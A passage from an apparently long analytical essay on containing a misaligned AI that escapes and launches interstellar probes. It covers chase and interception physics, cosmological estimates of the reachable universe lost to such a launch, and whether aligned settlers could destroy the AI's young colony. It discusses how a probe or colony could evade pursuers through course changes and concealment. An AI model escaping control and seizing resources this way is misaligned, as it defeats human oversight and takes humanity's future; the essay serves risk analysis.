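People would have decades to respond to a probe travelling at 0.1*c*, but if it left at 0.99*c*, even a radio message would have to follow within 16 days to reach its target star first. The message would be useless unless something at the star could receive and act on it. These deadlines grow in proportion to the star's distance.

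Pursuers with slow engines might do better to wait for faster ones. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller 2017) studies this problem for ordinary exploration. The "incentive trap" is the risk that a later, faster craft will overtake an earlier one. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", travellers arrive after 500 years in flight to find that people who left later have already settled their destination.

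Heller found that the top speed of human vehicles has doubled about every 15 years, from a steam locomotive in 1804 to Voyager 1. If that rate continued, waiting for a faster vehicle would bring an earlier arrival only on journeys that currently take more than about 22 years. Suppose a rogue probe leaves for the nearest star at 0.1*c*, and its pursuers could launch at the same speed that day. They would arrive soonest by waiting about 15 years and launching at nearly 0.2*c*. They would reach the star about 36 years after the rogue launch, six years ahead of the probe.

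The same pursuers would be far too late to catch a probe travelling at 0.5*c*, which arrives after 8.5 years. Heller doesn't claim that the historical trend will continue, and friendly AI might speed up engineering a great deal. But no chaser can exceed light speed, so even one with a perfect engine would have to leave within 4.25 years of the probe's launch.

### Why drawing level is not enough

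A chaser that catches up still has to hit the probe. Seen from a probe at 0.5*c*, a chaser at 0.99*c* approaches at

(*u* − *v*)/(1 − *uv*/*c*²)

which is about 0.97*c*. The two would be within 300 kilometres of each other for about two thousandths of a second. A hit would certainly be fatal. One gram arriving at that speed releases as much energy as about 67,000 tonnes of TNT. The difficulty is knowing where to aim.

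Even if people measured the probe's course perfectly at launch, it could later change its sideways speed by one metre per second. After travelling one light year, which takes two years at 0.5*c*, it would be about 63,000 kilometres off the expected line. The change would use almost no fuel, and nobody on Earth could see it.

The pursuers could fill the whole area with dust. One grain per square metre, each weighing a hundred-millionth of a gram, would take about 125 tonnes. Each grain would hit with the energy of roughly two-thirds of a kilogram of TNT, and a probe one metre square would have a 63% chance of being struck. But accelerating that much dust to 0.99*c* would use more than 600 years of the world's electricity, thousands of times the energy needed to launch a one-tonne probe at 0.5*c* with no fuel for braking. If the probe changed its sideways speed by ten metres per second instead,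 the pursuers would need 100 times as much dust.

*The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) finds that an electric charge on a spacecraft would not deflect the larger dust grains. The probe might instead fly with a cloud of fine dust ahead of it, which would destroy incoming grains before they reached it. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) describes this as a simple defence against natural dust, which comes from ahead. To stop dust released by a faster pursuer, the probe would need a second cloud behind it. The pursuer would have to release its dust before drawing level, because dust released later would keep the pursuer's speed and move away from the probe.

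Homing chasers look more promising. A chaser with a good telescope might spot the probe from 1 AU away, but at 0.97*c* it would then have less than nine minutes to correct its course. Closing a gap of 63,000 kilometres in that time would take a sideways acceleration of nearly 50 times Earth's gravity, even before allowing for relativity. Spreading a hundred chasers across the area would leave each with a much smaller gap to close and cut the acceleration to about five times Earth's gravity. A civilisation with enough energy and much faster craft might therefore succeed, although a larger course change by the probe would again make this harder.

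A chaser that missed would find it very difficult to try again. Jackson and Benford note that turning a ship travelling at half the speed of light takes a sizeable part of its total energy. To fly alongside the probe and take its time attacking, the chaser would have to carry fuel to shed most of its speed advantage.

Pursuers could instead reach the probe's target star first and wait. The probe has to slow down there, and its engine would make it easy for a nearby interceptor to see. But the interceptor has to stop too. With rocket exhaust at 0.1*c*, stopping from 0.99*c* would take a craft about 300 billion times as heavy as its payload, so the pursuers would need antimatter rockets or strong magnetic sails to keep most of their speed advantage. Without them, they could arrive first only if the probe were slow. If they arrived too late, they would face a colony instead of a spacecraft.

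### Firing a beam after the probe

Light could reach a fleeing probe sooner than anything else sent after it, and it doesn't have to slow down at the end. A laser beam could overheat the probe or damage its electronics. But every beam weakens with distance because it spreads, by an angle roughly equal to its wavelength divided by the width of the launcher.

Benford and Benford give a 100-terawatt beam for a 0.5*c* starship. It is one of the narrowest beams anyone has proposed, but after one light year it would be about 190 kilometres wide. A stationary object there would receive about 3,600 watts per square metre. A probe receding at 0.5*c* would receive a third of that, because its motion stretches the light waves and reduces how often they arrive. That is about 1,200 watts per square metre, slightly weaker than sunlight at Earth.

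At a tenth of a light year, the beam would be 100 times as intense. It could heat a dark plate to about 740°C, enough to melt aluminium, although a good mirror on the back of the probe would reflect most of the light. To hit the probe at that distance, the beam would have to leave within about five weeks of the launch. People could not build a 100-terawatt laser in that time, so they would need to have one already or capture the AI's launcher intact and turn it on the probe.

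The defenders would still have to find the probe. At a tenth of a light year, the beam would be only 19 kilometres wide, and a sideways change in velocity of one metre per second would by then have moved the probe about 6,300 kilometres. To cover every place the probe could be, they would have to aim at more than 400,000 separate spots and hold the beam on each long enough to do damage. A beam is therefore most useful in the first hours or days, while telescopes can still follow the probe.

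## How much of the reachable universe one launch would forfeit

If nobody stops the probe, the size of the loss depends on how much space its descendants reach before anyone else does. In the worst case, they take everything that anyone from Earth could ever have reached, which is a finite region whose size cosmologists can estimate fairly well.

### Why the reachable universe is finite and shrinking

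Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that something leaving Earth now at light speed could eventually reach places up to 16.5 billion light years away today. The sphere within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. It holds less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe.

The limit exists because the expansion of space is accelerating. Distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already doubled at that rate, light leaving now would cross about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, measured on a map of the galaxies at today's scale. It would cross half that distance in the next 12 billion years, a quarter in the 12 billion after that, and so on, never covering more than about 17.3 billion light years in total. Ord's figure is slightly lower because space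 is expanding a little faster now, in proportion to its size, than it will later.

Many visible galaxies are therefore already out of reach. The limit lies at a redshift of about 1.8, where cosmic expansion has stretched the light we receive to 2.8 times its original wavelength. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are beyond this limit.

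Each year the limit moves inwards by about one light year on the map, and about three more galaxies pass out of reach for good. In roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, will still be reachable.

A craft that keeps up half the speed of light for the whole journey can go half as far as light can, so it can reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg give a much lower count for that speed because their probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them down. Ord's craft avoid this by stopping along the way and accelerating again.

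These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, never changes in density. In that case *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is −1. When Ord wrote, measurements put *w* within about 10% of −1. Any value between −1 and −1/3 would still leave only a finite number of galaxies in reach. The number would be unlimited if *w* were above −1/3. If *w* were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and atoms.

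### What delay costs, and what losing a region costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by waiting to settle space. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

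Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer. Bostrom estimated that lowering the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord (2020) also argues against haste in *The Precipice*, with figures that support even more patience. Humanity loses whole galaxies every year, but they make up only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so losing 1% would take about 50 million years.

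Stars also burn fuel while nobody is using their light, but this waste would be minor for a civilisation that could get energy from matter in other ways. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight, while matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook calculates that a civilisation expanding at 0.5*c* would lose about 0.0000019% of its eventual volume by starting 100 years late. It might lose nothing useful, because matter is clumped into galaxies with almost empty space between them.

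Losing a region to a rival is a different kind of loss from reaching it late, although people call both "astronomical waste". The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now typically use the phrase to mean failed or flawed expansion rather than late expansion. If a rogue AI took 29% of the galaxies that aligned settlers would otherwise have reached, the settlers would lose as much as if they had waited nearly two billion years to expand into an empty universe.

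A rival also makes delay matter more, because waiting another ten years, which would otherwise lose about two billionths of the reachable universe, might decide who gets most of it. The three cases below illustrate when that happens. They are not forecasts, and they assume that whoever reaches a place first keeps it and that no other civilisations are in the way.

### If the AI sends probes everywhere at once

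If a rogue AI launches probes at every reachable galaxy and aligned settlers launch theirs *T* years later at the same speed, the AI's probes will reach every galaxy *T* years before the settlers' do, because both take the same time to cover the same distance. Even a one-day lead would therefore get the AI to every galaxy first.

The settlers would keep the solar system and any places the AI had missed or where its probes had failed. There would be very few such places, except at the ends of the longest flights.

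Few escaping AIs could do this, because it would require something close to a Dyson swarm, and an AI that controlled that much of the solar system would probably have won already. An escaping AI is more likely to manage a single launch.

### If the AI sends one probe to a nearby star

Suppose the AI sends one probe to a star at distance *a*. The colony there needs *R* years to build up before it can launch probes toward distant targets in every direction. Aligned settlers start launching from the Sun *T* years after the AI's probe left, and all craft on both sides travel at speed *v*.

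Take a target that is very far away, at distance *D* from the Sun, and let *θ* be the angle in the sky between the target and the colony's star. The colony is closer to the target than the Sun is by about *a* cos *θ*. Its probes arrive after

*a*/*v* + *R* + (*D* − *a* cos *θ*)/*v*

years, while the settlers arrive after

*T* + *D*/*v*

years. *D*/*v* appears on both sides and cancels, so the distance to the target doesn't matter. The colony gets there first if

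cos *θ* > 1 − *v*(*T* − *R*)/*a*

The directions that meet this condition form a round patch of sky centred on the colony's star. A patch in which cos *θ* is greater than *x* covers (1 − *x*)/2 of the whole sky, so the AI's share of the distant universe is

*v*(*T* − *R*)/(2*a*)

The AI gets none of it if the result is below 0 and all of it if the result is above 1. The calculation is a simple case of Ord's rule for two civilisations that start expanding at different times. If you plot how far each could have travelled by each moment, their eventual border lies where the two plots meet.

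This example assumes that both sides travel at 0.5*c*, the star is 4.25 light years away and the build-up there takes five years. If the settlers leave ten years after the AI's first probe, the AI gets about 29% of the distant sky. If they leave after 22 years, it gets all of it. To win the part of the sky directly opposite its star, the colony's probes must pass the Sun before the settlers leave. That takes 22 years, with 8.5 for the first probe to reach the star, five for the build-up and 8.5 for the return flight.

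The table shows how the deadline changes with speed and build-up time. The 31-year build-up is the time Armstrong and Sandberg allow for dismantling Mercury, and the 500-year build-up is the time Freitas's probe needs to build its factory.

| Speed of both sides | Colony's build-up time | Settlers lose none of the distant sky if they start within | They lose half if they start after | They lose all of it if they start after |
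|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 5 years | 5 years | 47.5 years | 90 years |
| 0.5c | 5 years | 5 years | 13.5 years | 22 years |
| 0.99c | 5 years | 5 years | 9.3 years | 13.6 years |
| 0.5c | 31 years | 31 years | 39.5 years | 48 years |
| 0.5c | 500 years | 500 years | 508.5 years | 517 years |

The build-up time matters most, and five years is probably far too short. To claim distant galaxies, the colony needs enough industry to launch millions of probes. If it grows no faster than Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm, settlers who start within three decades lose only the colony's own surroundings. But *T* also has to include the time the settlers need to build industry on the same scale.

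The AI could claim a much larger share with a few more probes. Sending them to two stars on opposite sides of the Sun, each 4.25 light years away, would double its share to 59% if the settlers started after ten years. Reaching six evenly spaced stars at that distance would give it the whole sky. There aren't six stars that close, but six evenly spaced stars ten light years away would still give the AI everything if the settlers started after about 13.5 years.

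An AI that sent its only probe to a distant star to avoid discovery would give up much of its head start, and with it most of its share of the reachable universe, unless it expected people to stay at home. If the star were 100 light years away and settlers started ten years after the AI, the AI would get about 1% of the distant sky. The settlers would lose all of it only if they waited 405 years.

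### If the later side is faster

A head start matters very little against a faster rival. The overtaking formula gives the distance at which a faster craft catches up with one launched earlier, and the faster side reaches everything beyond that distance first. If the AI launches probes in every direction at 0.5*c* and aligned settlers follow 300 years later at 0.55*c*, the settlers arrive first everywhere beyond 1,650 light years. That region includes most of the Milky Way and every other galaxy.

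The settlers' advantage in speed can be very small. If the AI's probes fly at 0.99*c* and the settlers' craft at 0.999*c*, a lead of 300 years lets the AI reach first only the places within about 33,000 light years. Even if the AI's probes had a lead of a million years and flew at 0.5*c*, settlers travelling at 0.51*c* would overtake them about 25 million light years away. At the average density Ord uses, the AI would end up with about 60 galaxies, and the settlers could reach more than 2.5 billion others.

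Faster craft can also reach more galaxies. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, settlers who could sustain 0.8*c* could reach four times as many as an AI limited to 0.5*c*.

Settlers, like pursuers, can therefore gain by waiting for better engines. In the single-probe example, settlers who launch ten years after the AI and travel at the same speed lose 29% of the distant sky. If they waited another 50 years and then launched at 0.6*c*, the AI would get at most the region within 180 light years of the Sun, which contains roughly 100,000 stars. They could also launch at once and send faster craft later.

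But this works only if the settlers stay faster than the AI's probes for long enough. At 0.6*c*, the settlers would take 300 years to overtake the first probes, and the AI's colony could develop faster craft in the meantime. If the probes travelled at 0.99*c* and the settlers at 0.999*c*, overtaking would take more than 30,000 years. An AI still at large on Earth might also send its colony better designs by radio.

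If both sides eventually reach the same top speed, the outcome depends on who first launches at that speed. Suppose the AI's first probe travels at only 0.1*c*, but both sides can later launch at 0.99*c*. The probe takes 42.5 years to reach the nearest star, and the colony then needs five years to build up. Settlers who start launching at 0.99*c* within about 43 years of the escape lose none of the distant universe, while those who start after about 52 years lose all of it. Braking from high speed is so difficult that a first probe at 0.1*c* is more plausible than one at 0.5*c*, and the slower probe gives people several decades to respond.

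How fast a civilisation spreads depends on how long it stops along the way as well as how fast it flies. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) describe a civilisation that stops at new resources, develops them for a while and uses them to travel on. If each hop is five light years at 0.5*c* and each stop takes five years, the frontier moves at about 0.33*c*. If each stop takes ten years, it moves at 0.25*c*. When both sides spread in short hops, the one with faster factories wins, just as if it had faster ships. Stops matter much less between galaxies, because the flights take millions of years.

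### What other civilisations would have taken

Some of the galaxies a rogue AI took might have gone to aliens anyway. Bostrom observes in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that nobody else will settle it before we arrive.

Hanson and colleagues tried to estimate how much would be left for us. They model "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy, stop other civilisations from arising there, and keep it unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. The model has three unknowns, which they estimate as follows:

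- The first is how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time. If life must pass through *n* very unlikely steps, the chance that it has done so by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. From the history of life on Earth, they take six as a middle value for *n*, so doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.
- The second is how often grabby civilisations appear. They treat today as a typical date for one to begin, whether or not humans ever become one.
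- The third is how fast these civilisations expand. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see large altered regions in the sky. We see none, so they must be fast enough that we have little warning before they arrive.

The model also offers an explanation for why humans appeared so early. Some stars will last for trillions of years, so without grabby civilisations, nearly all advanced life should arise much later than we did. But if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who sees an empty sky must live early.

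Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If so, everyone from Earth could together control at most about a thousandth of the galaxies in the reachable universe. This also limits how much we could lose to a rogue AI, though 30 million galaxies would still be a very large loss. Aliens would stop humans or a rogue AI at nearly the same border, whichever left Earth first, because a delay of a few decades makes almost no difference over such distances.

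Cook's results show how uncertain that limit is. In one of his example worlds, about 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and one from Earth would get around 0.1% of what it could have reached at light speed. In another, only about 150 appear in each volume, and the one from Earth would get 31%.

The evidence doesn't settle which world is more likely, because the answer depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to worlds with more observers like us, Cook finds it almost certain that many grabby civilisations will occupy space we could have reached. The self-sampling assumption instead treats us as a random member of some group of observers who actually exist. If that group is everyone in civilisations that haven't yet become grabby, Cook is about 85% confident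 that no grabby civilisation will arise within our reach. But that conclusion reverses if we take it as certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used the second rule and reached the opposite conclusion, so Cook suggested they might have made an error. Hanson replied in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. The disagreement affects the size of the loss more than any engineering estimate does, because the two sides differ on whether Earth's civilisation would have almost everything within reach or a small part of it.

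The model also covers only aliens who visibly change the space they hold. Ivliev argues that the model limits how common expanding civilisations can be, but doesn't rule out a quiet expansion by machines. Ord describes how such a civilisation could stay hidden by settling each galaxy but delaying any visible activity until the light could no longer reach anyone outside its territory. Its neighbours would then discover it only when they met it.

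The size of the loss may also depend on who gets the galaxies that humans don't. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring* assumes that aliens would eventually use 84% of the resources that humanity's descendants failed to claim, and would create about 90% as much value with them. On these assumptions, if an aligned expansion from Earth is worth 100, staying at home is worth about 75 (84% of 90), because aliens would take over most of the space. An expansion by an AI that creates nothing of value is worth 0, because it would keep the aliens out.

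On these figures, a rogue launch would do great harm even if humans never planned to leave the solar system. People who had already lost Earth to a misaligned AI would still have a strong reason to stop it from launching probes.

The 84% figure is very uncertain. It relies on a disputed view in decision theory that people should choose as if they were also choosing for exact copies of themselves elsewhere in the universe. The 90% figure is a guess about aliens that nobody has observed. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* warns that settlement by aliens or an uncontrolled AI might be worse than settlement by humans or their descendants. If most aliens would use their galaxies badly, a rogue AI that kept them out would do less additional harm.

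### Whether half as much space is half as good

Counting galaxies measures the loss only if value grows in proportion to resources. Total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible in the universe, usually assume it does. On this view, twice as many stars could support twice as many happy lives, so losing 29% of the stars loses 29% of the value. Others think value grows more slowly than resources, or that a civilisation with a million stars already has almost everything worth having.

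The table compares three assumptions about how value depends on the number of stars, *n*, for settlers who could otherwise have had 10²² stars, the middle of Ord's range. In the first, value is proportional to *n*. In the second, it is proportional to log *n*, so each tenfold increase in stars adds the same amount of value. In the third, it is *n*/(*n* + 1,000,000), which levels off soon after the first few million stars.

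| What the settlers lose | Value lost if proportional | Value lost if logarithmic | Value lost if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% of the stars | 29% | 0.7% | Practically none |
| 99% of the stars | 99% | 9% | Practically none |
| Everything outside the Milky Way | Practically all | 48% | 0.0004% |
| Everything except the Sun | Practically all | All | Practically all |

Under the third assumption, an escape is a disaster only if it leaves the settlers with almost nothing. In the example with a 22-year deadline, settlers who started one month early would keep only about 0.5% of the distant sky. That would still be about 50 million trillion stars, so they would lose almost no value under the third assumption, but 99.5% of it under the first.

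Bostrom points out that astronomical losses can matter even if value isn't strictly proportional to resources. Diversity, for example, might grow more slowly as the population rises. But if a significant part of what matters keeps growing in proportion to resources, losing a large share of them still loses a lot of value. If half of the value were proportional to resources and half had levelled off, losing 29% of the stars would lose about 14.5% of the value.

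The value of more resources to people alive today may level off much sooner. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. However, future technology might let people turn extra resources into much longer lives and greater mental abilities, and nobody knows whether those benefits would level off as quickly.

For people who care about average rather than total happiness, the stakes in Cook's model depend on how large Earth's share is compared with the space that all grabby civilisations control. Losing all of Earth's share to a rogue AI would hardly change the average if aliens held a thousand times as much, but if there were no aliens, the average would depend almost entirely on whether humans or the AI controlled that share.

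These views concern the good that settlers could have done with the stars. If the AI's colonies contained suffering, that harm might grow in proportion to the colonies' size, even if extra space no longer added much value to the settlers' own civilisation. The result could then be terrible if the AI took a large share, even though the settlers had all the space they needed.

The choice of assumption also affects which risks are worth taking. If value is proportional to resources, a certain loss of 29% of the reachable universe is as bad as a 29% chance of losing it all. If value levels off as resources grow, the certain loss hardly matters and the gamble is far worse. People who hold the second view should be willing to give an AI a large part of space in return for a small reduction in the risk that it takes everything, as long as it does no serious harm with its part.

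## Whether a later aligned expansion could dislodge an established colony

A head start in settling space causes a permanent loss only if whoever reaches a star first can keep it. Aligned settlers who arrived later might still drive a rogue AI out, especially if they held many more stars by then. In a detailed analysis published in November 2025, Beren Millidge concluded that a mature civilisation is very hard to dislodge. But he mainly considered war between galaxies, whereas a rogue AI's first colony would probably be at a neighbouring star.

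### War between two galaxies

Millidge imagines an attack on the Milky Way from Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. He assumes that each side uses all the energy of its galaxy and has no useful technology left to invent, and that nothing travels faster than light. He considers three kinds of weapon.

The first is a laser powered by a star. It gives no warning, because the first light to reach the defender is the attack itself. Lasers from many stars, aimed at one spot, could together deliver about 10³⁵ watts. But the attacker sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict a star's motion over those five million years well enough to hit it, but not the motion of a habitat that keeps changing its orbit at random. Millidge therefore advises defenders to draw the hydrogen out of their stars (star lifting)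 and share it among billions of mobile, fusion-powered habitats. This wastes some energy and slows thinking, because messages take longer to pass between scattered computers.

A relativistic kill vehicle can correct its aim as it approaches, so it can hit a moving habitat. But at 0.9*c* it would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, which gives the defender time to prepare. The defender only has to push it slightly sideways to make it miss, and space is so empty that it will probably never hit anything else. Lasers could supply the push and blind its sensors. Clouds of dust around the galaxy could damage it and make it easier to see. Sandberg explained in an interview with Rob Wiblin that armour wouldn't protect it from the dust, because above a certain speed a grain carries more energy than the chemical bonds in any shield can withstand.

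The last weapon is an invasion craft, which has to stop when it arrives. Its engine would point at the defenders as it braked, perhaps for thousands of years, and they could hardly miss it. Braking also takes a lot of fuel. Wiblin, who retold Millidge's analysis in a March 2026 video, says that slowing down takes about as much equipment as speeding up. The penalty is far worse for a rocket that does both, because stopping squares the ratio of its fueled mass to its empty mass. Attackers from Andromeda could launch their craft with lasers or a coilgun, leaving them to carry fuel only for braking, but they would have no such equipment in the Milky Way to slow the craft down.

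Millidge expects an attacker to combine all three weapons. Beams and projectiles would arrive together after millions of years of planning, and further waves would follow for millions of years more. Once they had worn down the defences, small self-replicating probes would get through, build industry from the wreckage and eventually make beam weapons inside the defender's galaxy. The defender would therefore have to watch the whole galaxy for any machine that started gathering resources.

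He concludes that a prepared defender would use much less energy than the attacker, and that the attacker would lose more in the war than it could gain by winning. Each galaxy would then stay with whoever settled it first, perhaps after short wars between settlers who arrived at about the same time. He allows two exceptions. An attacker might hate the defender enough to accept the loss, or a young defender might still have all its industry in easy targets around its stars. Both exceptions could help aligned settlers attacking a new rogue colony, since its industry might still be exposed and they would have reasons to remove the AI besides gaining its star.

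### How well the beam and projectile calculations hold up

In May 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* quoted the analysis's passage on invasion craft, bringing the analysis to a wider audience. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raised nine objections to the physics but accepted that the conclusion is probably right.

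The most serious objection concerns how far the laser beam spreads. The width of the spot it makes is roughly

*λL*/*D*

Here *λ* is the wavelength, *L* is the distance and *D* is the width of the launcher, or aperture. Millidge proposed apertures thousands of kilometres across and spots a few hundred kilometres wide. With a wavelength of one micrometre, an aperture of 5,000 kilometres would make a spot in Andromeda about 4.7 million kilometres wide. A 300-kilometre spot would require an aperture of about 80 million kilometres, half the distance from Earth to the Sun. The critique overcorrects with a figure of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which is at least a thousand times too large.

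The launcher's laser array would also need to have almost no gaps, because wide gaps would send most of its light outside the central spot. A telescope, by contrast, can combine light from widely spaced mirrors.

These corrections make the weapon less precise but still deadly. If lasers with 5,000-kilometre apertures spread 10³⁵ watts over the wider spot, Earth would intercept less than a hundred-thousandth of the light. In about five minutes, that would still deliver the roughly 2 × 10³² joules needed to pull the planet apart. With the whole beam on target, it would take about two milliseconds. Millidge gives ten microseconds and Wiblin a few microseconds, but the rounded figures they both use, 10³² joules and 10³⁵ watts, work out to one millisecond.

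The critique also objects that lasers spread across a galaxy could not coordinate quickly enough to act as one array. They would not need to, because each star's laser could aim at the same place separately, with the timing set thousands of years in advance.

The critique's figures for kill vehicles support Millidge, even though they make defence look energy-intensive. Its example is a million-tonne projectile travelling at 0.9*c*, which the defender first sees one light hour away. Pushing the projectile sideways at 25 metres per second would make it miss by 100 kilometres after 4,000 seconds, and the critique estimates that this would take about 10²⁰ joules. But the light that reveals the projectile takes an hour to arrive, so the defender has only 400 seconds before impact. A laser fired at once would reach the projectile with about 210 seconds left, so the push would have to be about 480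 metres per second. That would take roughly 2 × 10²¹ joules, still only about a sixty-thousandth of the energy needed to launch the projectile. The defender is more likely to run out of time, or to face too many projectiles at once, than to run out of energy.

### Why a neighbouring star is easier to attack

Millidge thinks, however, that attack and defence are "much more finely balanced" between neighbouring solar systems or between factions within one galaxy, with only a small advantage for the defender. The table shows how much difference the shorter distance makes.

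| | From Andromeda | From the nearest star |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when a beam arrives | 5 million years | 8.5 years |
| Warning of a projectile at 0.9c, if the defender sees the launch | 280,000 years | Less than six months |
| Aperture needed for a 1,000-kilometre spot | 24 million kilometres | 40 kilometres |
| How far a target drifts if it changes speed by one metre per second | 160 billion kilometres | 270,000 kilometres |

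Aligned settlers attacking a colony at the nearest star would have the advantages in the last column. Suppose they powered a laser with a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output and focused it on a spot 1,000 kilometres wide. Iron that absorbed all the light would boil away at about a metre every 15 seconds. An aperture 40 kilometres wide could focus the beam but could not survive that much power. If each square metre could emit a million watts, the aperture would have to be about 70,000 kilometres across. Settlers with even a small part of a Dyson swarm could build one that size.

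Dodging would also be harder. If the target had changed its speed by one metre per second, the laser would have to cover about 290,000 spots to be sure of hitting it, which would take around 50 days at 15 seconds per spot. An attacker in Andromeda with a 300-kilometre spot would have to cover more than a billion billion spots. A colony near the Sun could make larger and more frequent course changes, but these take fuel, and mines on an asteroid can't move unless the asteroid does.

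A finished Dyson swarm would be vulnerable too. If it contained half of Mercury's mass, boiling all of it would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in an hour. Attackers beaming light from another star would need longer, because some of the light would miss or bounce off and the colony would keep repairing its collectors. Even so, a full swarm around one star could do enormous damage to a swarm around the next.

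In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg similarly says that distance protects people because a target can move before a weapon arrives. A missile fired at Mars takes months to get there, whereas everything in Earth orbit is dangerously close together. He expects war to be unlikely at some scales and more likely at others. Attacking another star would be hard at first, but civilisations might later learn to cross interstellar distances so well that each solar system becomes "easily accessible". The most distant regions would be the safest because cosmic expansion is carrying them apart, but this doesn't protect a colony within the Milky Way.

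In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone thinks defence has a larger advantage, even between stars. Stone puts the balance between two stars with Dyson swarms at about 1:5 in favour of defence, and possibly as high as 1:20. At 1:5, a defender could use 20% of its star's output to hold out against an attacker using all the output of a similar star. The defender can see what is happening and respond at once, while an attacker 100 light years away has to wait a century after a strike to learn whether it worked. Repairing a swarm probably also takes far fewer resources than attacking one from another star.

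The debris field that Stone proposes around each star would also give warning of an attack, and it could be fairly light. A shell of dust as far from the star as Jupiter is from the Sun, with one grain per square metre, each weighing a hundred-millionth of a gram, would weigh about 70 billion tonnes, roughly as much as an asteroid four kilometres across. At 0.9*c*, each grain would strike with the energy of more than a quarter of a kilogram of TNT. However, the dust would barely affect a laser beam or a craft that had slowed down, and it would endanger the colony's own fast probes as they left.

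The physics that protects human settlements from a rogue colony also protects the colony from humans, but a much larger side could still win. If an attacker needs more than five times the defender's resources (a ratio of 1:5), a colony with one star could not overcome a single well-defended neighbour of the same brightness, but settlers with more than five such stars could overcome the colony. At 1:20, they would need more than 20 stars. At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere with a radius of about 8 light years contains five star systems on average, and a sphere with a radius of just under 13 light years contains 20. Settlers could therefore have enough stars well before they filled the galaxy, but only if they had developed those stars and the AI had not taken some of them first.

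Stars also differ greatly in how much energy they give off. Proxima Centauri emits less than a five-hundredth as much as the Sun, so a colony with a complete swarm there would be far weaker than settlers with a complete swarm around the Sun. An AI that expected a war would do better to choose Alpha Centauri A and B, which are almost as close to us and together emit about twice as much energy as the Sun.

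Stone's ratio is a personal judgement, and it assumes that attackers must capture a star and keep it. Settlers who wanted only to stop the AI could pursue the less demanding goal of wrecking its industry. They would still have to find any spacecraft the AI had hidden outside the system, since these could return and rebuild from the debris.

### The colony's first decades

All these defence estimates assume a developed colony. In its first years, a colony would have no debris field, few lasers and perhaps a single factory. Stone expects fighting to favour attackers for roughly the first 20 years, until the colony can build a primitive Dyson swarm, which would make it much harder to defeat. After at least another century, it could begin large-scale star lifting, which would give it more energy and free it from dependence on one place. This last stage is close to what Millidge recommends for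 a whole galaxy.

Attackers who wait until they can see the colony cannot respond until its light reaches them. The table shows the colony's age when each kind of attack arrives, assuming the colony is visible from its first day and the attackers are ready to fire.

| Attack | Colony 4.25 light years away | Colony 10 light years away | Colony 20 light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, or projectile at 0.99c | 8.5 years | 20 years | 40 years |
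| Craft at 0.5c | 13 years | 30 years | 60 years |
| Craft at 0.1c | 47 years | 110 years | 220 years |

On Stone's timetable, people could strike a colony at the nearest star while it was still weak, but only with fast weapons. If the colony were ten light years away, even a beam would arrive just as that period of weakness was ending.

The length of that period is a guess. A commenter on Stone's essay pointed out that a million-tonne colony that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. Stone agreed that machines might build collectors from asteroid material within days or weeks, though a shortage of some rare material could slow them. At that pace, the colony could have a full swarm before anyone on Earth saw it land. A 100-tonne seed factory that doubled once a year would reach only about 36,000 tonnes after 8.5 years.

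Finding a young colony would be harder than destroying it. A factory using a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, would give off less than a hundred-million-billionth as much energy as the Sun-like star it orbited. People might know which star the probe had gone to without knowing which asteroid it had landed on. A laser would be of little use without the colony's location, and a projectile at 0.9*c* would cross the system within hours, leaving little time to search. The colony would become easy to see as it grew, but by then it would be able to defend itself.

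People could do better by sending craft that stop and search. If they saw the probe leave, its direction of flight would probably reveal its destination, so they wouldn't have to wait for signs of a colony. A craft that left three years later at the same speed would arrive when the colony was three years old. It would carry its own self-replicating factory, and the two sides would compete to build the larger industry from the same asteroids.

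In that race, the colony's lead in years matters less than how many times it has doubled. If it has a head start of *H* years and both sides double every *d* years, the newcomers must bring

2^(*H*/*d*)

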